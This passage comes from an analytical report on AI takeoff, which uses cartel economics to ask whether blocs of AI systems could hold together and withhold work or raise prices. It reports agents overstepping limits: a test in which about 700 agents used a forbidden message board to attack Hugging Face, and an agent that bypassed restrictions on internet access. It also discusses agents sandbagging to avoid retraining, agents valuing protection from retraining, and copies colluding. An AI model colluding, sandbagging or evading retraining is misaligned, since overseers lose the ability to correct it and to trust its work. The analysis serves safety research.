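where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Real algorithms are not that restrictive, but to the extent that compute limits research, the developer with the most chips would gain more than the one with a slightly better model.

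AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI research nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them. The run then needs about half as much compute as before, and further large reductions have to wait until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this. A leader could jump ahead during a spurt and then lose much of its advantage as rivals went through the same one.

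People can be a bottleneck in the same way. Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that the company now doesn't have enough people to review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI made a company 12 times as fast at 55% of its work and no faster at the rest, the company would move only about twice as fast overall.

Over a longer period, revenue could also help a lead grow. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening within AI companies. This loop is slower than one that runs on software alone, but it doesn't require AI to do any research.

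### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, as measured by its R&D Automation Index, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the rise is more informative than the exact numbers.

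The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose what to work on, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. OpenAI had also said in July that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the starting share, so it could have gone from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

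None of this directly shows that models were improving faster. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the document, where it put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible.

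The closest thing to an outside measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

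There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. It rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR also acknowledged that progress might have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration was only 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

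Even so, the report weakens one of Naam's arguments. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he gives as one reason for doubt that progress showed no sign of accelerating, a claim that was easier to defend from public data alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models could be read as a single jump followed by normal progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. METR's findings don't answer a different objection, from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

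Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even at face value, the estimates don't meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If the internal model was about as good as Fable 5.2, it was some 11 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, so the gain grew by only about 6% per point.

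Public scores offer a rough check on whether Anthropic was pulling away. Between late April and 9 November 2026, its best released model gained about 18 ECI points and OpenAI's gained about seven, compared with about eight for each at the usual pace. This is what one would expect if Anthropic had doubled its pace and OpenAI hadn't. But the comparison ends on the day Anthropic released a new model, eight days before OpenAI released one, and Epoch AI changed its method in between. OpenAI had also held back a model over safety concerns. The scores are not yet good evidence that the gap is growing, but they are a reason to watch it over the next few releases.

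### Whether rivals would share the speed-up

Anthropic is trying to keep some of its methods to itself. It said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is the hoarding that Kokotajlo had in mind. His argument allows for some leaks, but it fails if a faster takeoff also makes ideas leak at least ten times faster.

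METR also learned of three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when the assessment ended. If the newest helps researchers twice as much as Mythos 5 did, rivals who can buy only the older model are at a disadvantage.

That disadvantage lasts only until the leader releases the model. Suppose a leader always uses a new model for three months and then sells it. A rival can then get the same help with programming and experiments three months after the leader did, so its lag needn't grow for lack of AI assistance. The leader could refuse to serve competitors, but they would still have their own models and the best open-weight ones.

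OpenAI doesn't need Anthropic's models to automate research, and it aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028. AI began to help with research while people were still doing most of it, and at least two developers reached that point at about the same time. This is much closer to what Christiano expected than to what Yudkowsky expected. Developers without a strong model of their own, or barred from buying the best ones, could fall behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

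The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the next stage to be more abrupt. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from doing sums unreliably to solving famous open problems in about three years. If he is right, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it has so far. Even then, a single winner would emerge only if the second developer didn't go through the same change soon afterwards.

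### Pauses and pacing

A leader may also have to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it held its largest planned training run until the 28th. In late September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

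These pauses lasted weeks, but a pause of the same length shrinks a lead more as progress speeds up. At the usual pace, a 90-day pause would erase most of a five-point lead. If the rival has doubled its pace, it gains about seven points in that time and overtakes the leader. The most capable models are also likely to be the first to show dangerous abilities, so safety problems will tend to delay the leader first.

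Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one developer alone would only change who was in the lead. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The proposed slowdown is voluntary, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that METR was documenting Anthropic's acceleration during the same weeks.

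Coordinated pacing could prolong a lead or erase it, depending on the terms. If every developer halved its pace, a five-point lead would last eight months instead of four. If they all stopped at an agreed level of capability, the lead would disappear once the followers reached that level. The leader therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a slower pace to a cap on capability.

### Whether a large gap would be decisive

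A developer could be far ahead in AI research and still be unable to overpower everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues think that progress is more likely to speed up first in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. A system could become extremely good at making training runs cheaper but remain ordinary at running a factory or winning an election. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes the stronger claim that AI can learn to solve the world's problems only through slow and expensive experience of them. If so, a developer couldn't gain a decisive advantage while keeping its best system inside a data centre.

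Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power if progress became self-sustaining. But *Soft-hard takeoff* summarises Christiano's view that runners-up with nearly equal AI systems could fight back fairly effectively. They could also combine against the leader. In the table's example, the four rivals together produce more than twice as much as the leader when output doubles every four months. When it doubles every month, the leader produces twice as much as all of them together, and when it doubles every two weeks, 16 times as much. Resistance therefore looks realistic at anything like the pace of 2026, but much less so if progress became several times faster while the lag stayed the same.

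A system could become the dominant member of a bloc long before it had a decisive advantage. If output doubled every month, rivals three months behind could immediately replace only a small part of the leader's work, but customers who could wait would still have an alternative.

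## What each distribution of capability implies for a bloc's cohesion

A system large enough to lead a bloc still has to keep the other members from serving customers the bloc refuses. Their temptation to do so depends largely on how the members divide the gain from acting together, as economists have found for ordinary cartels.

### When it pays to stay

Suppose a bloc gains V in every period, and one member's share of the gain is s. A period is the time the others need to notice cheating and respond. A member that cheats takes the whole of V once. The bloc then collapses, and nobody gains anything from it again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the member puts on a gain one period from now compared with the same gain today. Staying is worth

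sV × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = sV / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth V, so the member stays only if

δ ≥ 1 − s

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, derives this condition. The size of the prize, V, cancels out, so a bigger prize doesn't make members more loyal. To stay loyal, each member must put a weight on future gains of at least one minus its share, which is 0.5 for two equal members and 0.8 for five. If one member has 60% and four have 10% each, the leader needs only 0.4 but the small members need 0.9, so the small members defect first.

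The leader can keep the small members by giving up some of its share. If every member's weight is 0.85, each small member needs 15% of the gain. That leaves the leader with 40%, and it would stay at any weight above 0.6. But a member with weight δ needs a share of at least 1 − δ, and the shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the average weight of five members must be at least 0.8 however they divide the gain. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* also finds a threshold for the average weight, in a fuller model of firms that differ in patience.

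So far the cheat has had enough compute to take over all the bloc's work. If it can handle only a fraction c of the work, it gains less by cheating, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − s/c

A member with a 10% share and no spare compute has nothing to gain by cheating. With capacity for 20% of the work, it needs a weight of 0.5 to stay, and with capacity for 40%, it needs 0.75. A chip shortage would therefore help hold a bloc together, while a member that had just opened a large data centre would be a risk to it.

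### One dominant system

A leading member that receives 60% of the gain may be willing to uphold the bloc's terms alone. Suppose that withholding some work earns the bloc 100 and costs 50. The leader would come out 10 ahead even if it paid the whole cost, whereas a member with a 10% share would lose 40 by doing so. The small members can therefore leave the cost to the leader and still benefit from the higher price.

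How much the leader can achieve alone depends on how customers respond to price. If running costs are negligible and no other supplier increases its output, a supplier gains by withholding some work when its market share is larger than the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A supplier with a 60% share gains if the elasticity is below 0.6, but one with a 10% share gains only if it is below 0.1, and demand is rarely that inelastic.

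The leader is also the hardest member to punish. The simple condition assumes that a cheat gets nothing once the bloc has collapsed, but customers may still need a leader that the others can't replace. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, worked out what happens then. Suppose customers want 100 units of work. The leader has the capacity for 72 and each of four small members has the capacity for 12, and inside the bloc they do 60 and 10 each. If the leader cheats, it does 72 units for one period. After the collapse, the small members can do only 48 between them, so the leader can still charge the full price for the other 52. It stays only if

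60 ≥ 72 × (1 − δ) + 52 × δ

which means a weight of at least 0.6. The small members also need 0.6, because a collapse that barely hurts the leader leaves prices fairly high for everyone. With the same total capacity split equally among five members, any four could do 96 units, a cheat would be left with only 4, and the threshold would drop to 0.2.

The earlier conclusion that small members break first holds if they have enough spare compute to take over most of the work. By definition, the others can't replace a dominant member, so in its bloc the dominant member is more likely to break first. *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints* (Garrod and Olczak, 2014) reports a similar result for firms that can't see one another's sales. Collusion gets harder when the largest firm has more capacity, and also when the smallest has less.

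Real cartels nevertheless often contain firms of unequal size. Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, whose work Sokol summarises on a competition-policy site, explain this by adding a fixed cost of setting up the cartel. Moderately unequal firms are then best able to sustain a cartel, because the small ones still gain enough to stay. On this view, a leader with 40% of capability might hold a bloc together better than one with 20% or 60%, though the best share would depend on the costs.

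Experiments with AI agents give some support to the idea that a stronger member can lead. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market without telling them how demand worked. Two equally strong agents raised prices about 22% above the competitive level. When one agent used a 32-billion-parameter model and the other a 14-billion-parameter model, prices still rose by 21% but took much longer to settle. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. But the larger model had no bigger share of the market, so the experiment tests a lead in ability rather than in market share.

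A price leader can earn less than the sellers that follow it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. Google's Gemini started with the highest prices and pulled the others up. Yet in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek's model, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Such tolerance encourages more undercutting, although prices stayed high despite it in many of Lee's markets.

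### Two near-equals

Two equal members need a weight of only 0.5, the lowest threshold for any bloc of equals. Cheating is also easy to trace, because a member that loses customers knows where they probably went. Either member can end the arrangement, and the other can't keep it going alone if the one that leaves has spare chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were in roughly this position in late 2026.

The European Commission worried about this structure in 1992, when Nestlé wanted to buy the bottled-water company Perrier. Nestlé planned to pass one of Perrier's main brands, Volvic, to its rival BSN, which would have left two companies with about 38% of the French market each. The Commission thought two such similar companies could easily keep prices high. It approved the purchase only after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to a third company.

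If Nestlé had bought Perrier and kept Volvic, it could have supplied the entire market, while BSN could have supplied only about a third. Under Compte and colleagues' formula, the weight needed for collusion would have risen from about 0.6 to 0.75. The merger would have made a cartel harder to sustain but left customers facing one dominant company.

Two AI systems of equal size could still fail to cooperate because they value the future differently. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with one that cared only about immediate profit, prices rose by 10%, less than half the increase with two patient agents. Giving one agent less information about its rival's past prices cut the increase to 7%, since an agent can't credibly threaten to punish cheating it can't see.

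Developers a few months behind could take over most routine work, so the two leaders together could block only the hardest work, and only while they both stayed ahead.

### About five near-equals

In a bloc of five equal members, each gets only a fifth of the gain from cooperating and could take the other four-fifths by cheating. No member can punish a cheater without the others' help, and each would rather let someone else bear the cost of a price war. Compute was divided in a similar way among the five large American developers at the end of 2025.

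Some of the five might never join. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied a market in which some firms form a cartel and set the price while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the same price without holding anything back. If M(k) is what each member earns in a cartel of k firms, and F(k) is what each outsider earns, the cartel is internally stable when no member would gain by leaving:

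F(k − 1) ≤ M(k)

It is externally stable when no outsider would gain by joining:

M(k + 1) ≤ F(k)

A firm deciding whether to leave has to account for the price drop its departure would cause. With a finite number of identical firms, d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one cartel size always passes both tests. In their worked example, the only stable size is three, no matter how many other firms there are. The table applies the example's demand and costs to five firms, with competitive profit set at 100.

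| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 109 |
| 3 | 110 | 121 |
| 4 | 119 | 142 |
| 5 | 133 | none outside |

All five firms would be better off in a complete cartel than in competition, but a member that left it would earn 142 instead of 133. A member of a four-firm cartel would also gain by leaving, earning 121 instead of 119. In a cartel of three, a member would lose slightly by leaving, so this cartel is stable. It raises the price by only 10%, compared with 33% if all five took part. The model leaves out punishment for leaving, which could keep more members in, and it assumes that the firms are identical.

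Keppo and colleagues' agents also raised prices less as their number grew. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Lee found much stronger collusion among four sellers, but only with some models. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, four of Gemini captured 72%, and four of DeepSeek's model captured 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's model captured none, because their prices drifted too high and never settled.

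In Lee's market, a seller that undercuts three cooperating rivals can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one period, compared with 0.08 under full competition. If the others respond by competing fully, the seller does better by cooperating only if it values the next period's profit at least a little over half as much as this period's. This threshold is lower than the 0.75 that the simple condition gives for four equal sellers, because some of Lee's simulated customers stay with their usual seller even when another is cheaper. Customers who have built their software around one AI model would similarly make undercutting less profitable.

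A bloc of five different models might be only as steady as its most erratic member. Two sellers using OpenAI's model were enough to stop any of Lee's four-seller markets from settling. Mixing models otherwise did little to reduce collusion, and only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. These were small models with their reasoning turned down, so the companies' best systems may not rank the same way.

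High prices also don't prove that the agents would punish a cheat. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents might charge a lot because they misread the market. Such prices could last until someone tried undercutting them, then collapse at once. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI agents can arrive at high prices than that they could hold a bloc together under pressure.

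### A leading group with open-weight models behind it

Even a fully cohesive bloc of the leading closed systems could do only limited harm to customers who can run an open-weight model instead.

Suppose a closed model does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $20 to use, which leaves the customer $80 better off. An open-weight model does the job less well, so the result is worth $90, and running it costs $25. The customer is then $65 better off. If the bloc refuses the job, the customer loses $15, not $80. For the same reason, the bloc could raise its price from $20 to at most $35 before the customer switched. In general,

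greatest loss = net value of the bloc's model − net value of the best outside model the customer can run

Ivaldi and colleagues give the equivalent result for two firms of unequal quality. If the weaker firm sells at cost, the better one can charge only the extra amount that customers will pay for the difference in quality.

The limit is much higher for jobs that no outside model can do yet, because a customer who is refused loses the full net value of the work. It would also be higher if a refusal sent millions of customers to the same cloud companies, since chip prices would rise and some customers might find no capacity at any price.

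Outside models also make members less loyal by reducing the future gain they would lose by defecting. In Ivaldi and colleagues' version, each later period has a chance μ that an entrant appears and wipes out that period's gain. Two equal members then stay loyal only if the weight they put on future gains is at least 1/(2 − μ). With a 50% chance of entry, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. By the same reasoning, it rises from 0.8 to 0.89 for five equal members.

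An open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is published, so the bloc permanently loses its gain from withholding for any work the model does well. If the members knew the release date, each would want to cheat just before it, when they had no future gains left to lose. Expecting this, they would also have no reason to hold back in the period before that, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date therefore helps hold the bloc together, as does a steady supply of new abilities to withhold.

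The bloc also could not solve the problem by recruiting the people who run open models. If a thousand people own the same weights, each has a negligible effect on the price, so each would do better staying outside the bloc and serving customers at the price it had raised. D'Aspremont and colleagues found that no cartel is stable when every firm is this small.

### What turnover does to a leader's threats

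The median model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. If models lose the lead at a constant rate, the chance that the current leader will still be ahead after t weeks is

2^(−t/7)

which is 0.67 after four weeks. A member that might lose its position has less reason to protect future gains. In one of Ivaldi and colleagues' examples, an innovator may drive the existing firms out of the market in any period. The weight on the next period is then the firm's ordinary patience multiplied by its chance of surviving. If the others take four weeks to respond to cheating, even a perfectly patient leader has a weight of only 0.67. That is enough for two equals but not for five.

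Faster detection of cheating would help a lot. The table shows how quickly members would have to respond if they were perfectly patient, had spare compute for all the work, and expected the bloc to end as soon as its best model lost the lead.

| Member | Weight needed | Longest time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with 60% | 0.4 | 9 weeks |
| One of two equals | 0.5 | 7 weeks |
| One of five equals | 0.8 | 16 days |
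| Small member with 10% | 0.9 | 7 days |

AI agents might well notice a cheat within days, since prices and refusals are often public. Private contracts would be much harder to detect. The table also overstates how much a model loses when another narrowly passes it, and a bloc that depends on its members' compute would be barely affected. The calculation fits best where the bloc's power comes from something only the leading model can do.

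The prospect of losing the lead weakens a leader's threats more than its promises. A price war costs the leader money now and is worthwhile only if the other members behave better later, when another model may be getting the benefit. If the rate of losing the lead is constant, a leader that threatens six months of punishment has about an 8% chance of still being in front when it ends, so the other members could reasonably cheat and wait for the leader to change.

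A leader's threats could be more believable if its successor honoured them. If a developer's next model always kept to the old terms, only nine of the 17 changes would count as losses, namely those that passed the lead to another developer. The chance of surviving four weeks would then rise from 0.67 to about 0.81, just enough for five equals.

Some continuity is plausible because the same developer usually trains the successor with similar methods and data, and the new model may be able to read records of what its predecessor did. It would also inherit most of its predecessor's customers, so terms that were profitable before would probably remain so.

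But the successor made no promise, and its training may have given it different habits. Lee found very large differences in how models from different companies set prices. This shows that not every capable model is willing to collude, though it doesn't show how much successive models from one company differ. The developer would also have months to train the behaviour away if it knew about it. Even if the successor kept the terms, the old model would have a reason to care only if it valued what happened after its retirement.

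### From firms to AI agents

The cohesion condition assumes that members want a gain they can divide. Firms want profit, but the money a model earns goes to its developer. In the pricing experiments, the agents pursued profit because the researchers told them to. An agent with aims of its own might want more computing power or protection from retraining, and members could quarrel over how to share these.

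A bloc might instead want an outcome that every member would enjoy in full, such as stopping a certain weapon from being built. A member that cheated would then destroy what it wanted, and the condition involving s wouldn't apply. Each member might still leave the work to the others, but a bloc with a common aim could be much more cohesive than a cartel with the same distribution of capability. Copies of one model might also cooperate simply because they reason alike.

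A few words of instruction can also change an AI agent's patience, unlike a firm's. Keppo and colleagues told agents how far ahead to look, and the agents' prices rose and fell accordingly. An agent that cares only about finishing its present task puts no weight on the next period, so no share of the gain would keep it in a bloc. A developer could weaken a bloc by giving its agents short tasks with no stake in later ones, although this would also make them less useful for long projects.

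Control of the chips matters even more. Unlike a cartel member, which still owns its factory if it refuses orders, a model that refuses work can lose its chips the same day if the developer has another model good enough to replace it.

Developers can also retrain a member, which has the same effect on its calculations as turnover. Suppose the others need four weeks to respond to cheating, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will retrain or replace the model in that time. Multiplying the 50% chance that it doesn't by the 0.67 chance of keeping the lead gives a weight of at most 0.34. Even a leader with a 60% share would then fall short of the 0.4 it needs. Competition between developers worsens the bloc's problem, since the first to repair its model could serve all the customers whom the other models were refusing. A single dominant developer would face less pressure from rivals,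 but it would also lose the most revenue.

The chance that developers retrain a model depends on whether anyone notices its behavior and objects. An open refusal is easy to notice, but a model that deliberately did certain work slightly badly could be hard to tell from one that lacked the ability. Developers would have little reason to object to agents that quietly kept prices high, because the developers or their customers would collect the extra profit. A bloc that raised prices could therefore last much longer than one that withheld work from the companies running it.

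## Whether copies of one model act as one member

The cohesion condition treats each member of a bloc as one decision-maker. But a model may run as millions of copies, each deciding what to do about its own task. If a model accounts for 60% of the world's running copies and they all decide separately, they may be worth no more than the same number of unrelated agents. D'Aspremont and colleagues found that very many tiny firms can't hold a cartel together.

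Copies of one model are probably more united than a group of tiny firms. They have the same weights, so in the same situation they will mostly pursue the same thing, and they may reach the same decision without communicating. If they also have a common aim, no copy has a private gain to pursue.

Copies of one model are rarely in the same situation. One may be negotiating for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, each with instructions to get the best price. After a week of work, they will also have different records of what has happened. Owners of an open-weight model may have trained their copies further, so even the weights can differ.

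### A copy's choice as evidence

Suppose two players each receive 10 points and can put any number of them into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it evenly. If both players contribute everything, each ends up with 16 points, compared with 10 if both contribute nothing. But a player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its points, whatever the other does.

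A player who counts only the effects that its choice causes will therefore contribute nothing. Philosophers call this approach causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice reveals. If the other player is a copy, deciding to contribute is evidence that the copy will contribute too. Let p be the chance that the copy makes the same choice. The expected advantage of contributing all 10 points over contributing none is then

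8 × (2p − 1) − 2

which is positive if p is above 62.5%. With four players and the same multiplier, p has to be above 75%, and with thousands of players about 81%. Large numbers are fatal to an ordinary cartel, but they would hardly weaken cooperation among copies that reasoned this way and were similar enough.

Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. A defender of causal decision theory would say that the player can't affect the copy's choice, so giving up points in the hope of a match is wishful thinking. Copies also don't always make the same choice, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can give two different answers to the same question.

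### Experiments with copies

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play this game for 20 rounds. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3. In some games they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told it that it was playing against itself. They also told the models to put the group first, told them to put themselves first, or gave neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination.

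They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions. They didn't remind the models every round who they were playing, and they didn't ask for reasons before each move. The table shows how much a model's average contribution, out of 10 points, changed when it believed it was playing itself.

| Model | Both put the group first | The same, reworded | Both put themselves first | The same, reworded |
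|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The selfish models in the first version behaved roughly as evidential decision theory recommends, since a selfish player should contribute if it expects its twin to match. But the models that put the group first contributed less when they thought they were playing themselves, which the theory doesn't explain. Most of the effect also disappeared with the new instructions. Because Long and Teplica changed several things at once, it is hard to tell which changes mattered.

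In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together, and only some of the groups knew it. Copies of Sonnet 4 that put the group first contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also contributed more, but selfish copies of Llama 4 contributed less and stopped cooperating earlier. Only seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

The most useful result for judging unity comes from the Llama 4 copies that had no instruction about whom to favour. Their contributions fell towards zero whether or not they knew they were playing themselves. The copies acted alike in keeping their points, so high correlation between copies does not guarantee cooperation. This evidence is limited because the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the points were worth nothing.

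Lee's pricing experiments compared groups of copies with mixed groups more directly. In these experiments, a model's own tendencies seem to have mattered more than whether it was interacting with copies of itself.

Copies also have to recognise one another before they can favour one another. Long and Teplica cite one study in which models could tell their own writing from other models' and another that found no consistent ability to do so. Their own first experiment suggests a further problem for a bloc, which is that a stranger could get a selfish agent to cooperate by claiming to be its copy.

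### Participation in a real incident

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Participation was 58%, but many of the other agents weren't active at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents' shared origin doesn't fully explain this. OpenAI had launched agents based on several models, although one internal model was the main one involved. The agents could also talk to each other and had similar tasks.

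Whether 58% or 90% of a model's copies act together could decide whether the model is dominant. Suppose a model accounts for 60% of the world's AI copies, and withholding work only has an effect if at least 51% of all copies take part. The model then needs at least 85% of its own copies to join. If 90% joined, they would make up 54% of all copies, but 58% would make up only 35%.

Even if 90% of copies refuse a job, a customer turned down by one copy can ask another. If the customer reaches copies at random, ten attempts give a 65% chance of finding a willing one. This would help someone with a small, urgent job, but the willing copies couldn't serve everyone at once because they would have only 6% of the world's capacity.

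### Different models that make the same mistakes

Models from different developers can be surprisingly similar too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The study used 71 models from a Stanford leaderboard and 349 from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

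Even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Comparing pairs of models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with chance. On the Stanford leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often than other pairs, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared company was associated with about seven points more agreement, and the same difference in accuracy with about five. Frontier models from different developers may therefore be more alike than one would expect.

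Models that make similar choices could look like a bloc without having agreed to act together. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the overlap in rejections reflected good judgement.

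A customer with an unusual request could similarly find that every leading model refuses it. No model would be giving up anything for the others, so they would have no agreement to break. But any developer that wanted those customers could retrain its model to accept such requests. Giving the same answers to test questions is also weak evidence that two models would keep a bargain.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

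A model can also pick up habits from another model's outputs, sometimes when nobody can see those habits in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a student, which shared the teacher's base model, only on those numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

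If such traits spread easily, distillation could give models from rival developers the same aims without anyone noticing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was weak or absent when the addition was too small or too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1.

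The effect also depended on the opening instructions. An untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, a student model named them in 50.4% of answers when given the same standard opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. A sentence or two at the start of a conversation can therefore give two copies with identical weights quite different preferences.

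Nief and colleagues experimented on small open models, so their results may not hold for larger ones. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains the versions that customers adapt.

Even so, subliminal learning gives little reason to expect that a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers would inherit hidden aims from Claude, because the two start from different base models. The Chinese model could still learn anything that Claude's answers openly display, such as a habit of cooperating with other agents or of refusing certain work. A hidden trait would be more likely to pass between successive models from one developer, if they share a base model and the developer trains one on the other's outputs. It could also pass between models that different companies have adapted from the same open-weight model.

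### Drexler's case for diversity

Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent collusion by using different AI systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| there are few actors | there are many actors |
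| a few defectors don't matter | one defector is enough to ruin it |
| the actors have similar histories and aims | the actors are diverse or have opposing aims |
| any two of them can communicate | they have few channels for communicating |
| they decide repeatedly and can see what the others do | each decides once and sees little |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

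Drexler mainly has in mind systems that answer questions. Several different systems could propose a plan while others competed to find flaws in it. Each would have no memory of earlier problems and only the information it needed for its part. Any of the critics could expose a system that helped hide a flaw. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and criticism also improve the answers.

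Critics reply that people can't count on keeping AI systems divided if the systems are much cleverer than they are. If 20 such systems could all do better by cooperating, they might find a way to do so that their designers had missed. For example, each could predict how the others would decide and cooperate only with those likely to cooperate in return. Different aims wouldn't prevent this unless they were directly opposed, because the systems could still all gain from a deal. But systems that could read one another's aims so well could also find allies that were on people's side.

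Drexler claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion, so an example of agents that do collude doesn't refute him. But his claim gives little reason to expect that arrangements without his safeguards would resist it. An agent that spends weeks on a project needs a memory and contact with others, and both make collusion easier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another but still found a way to communicate.

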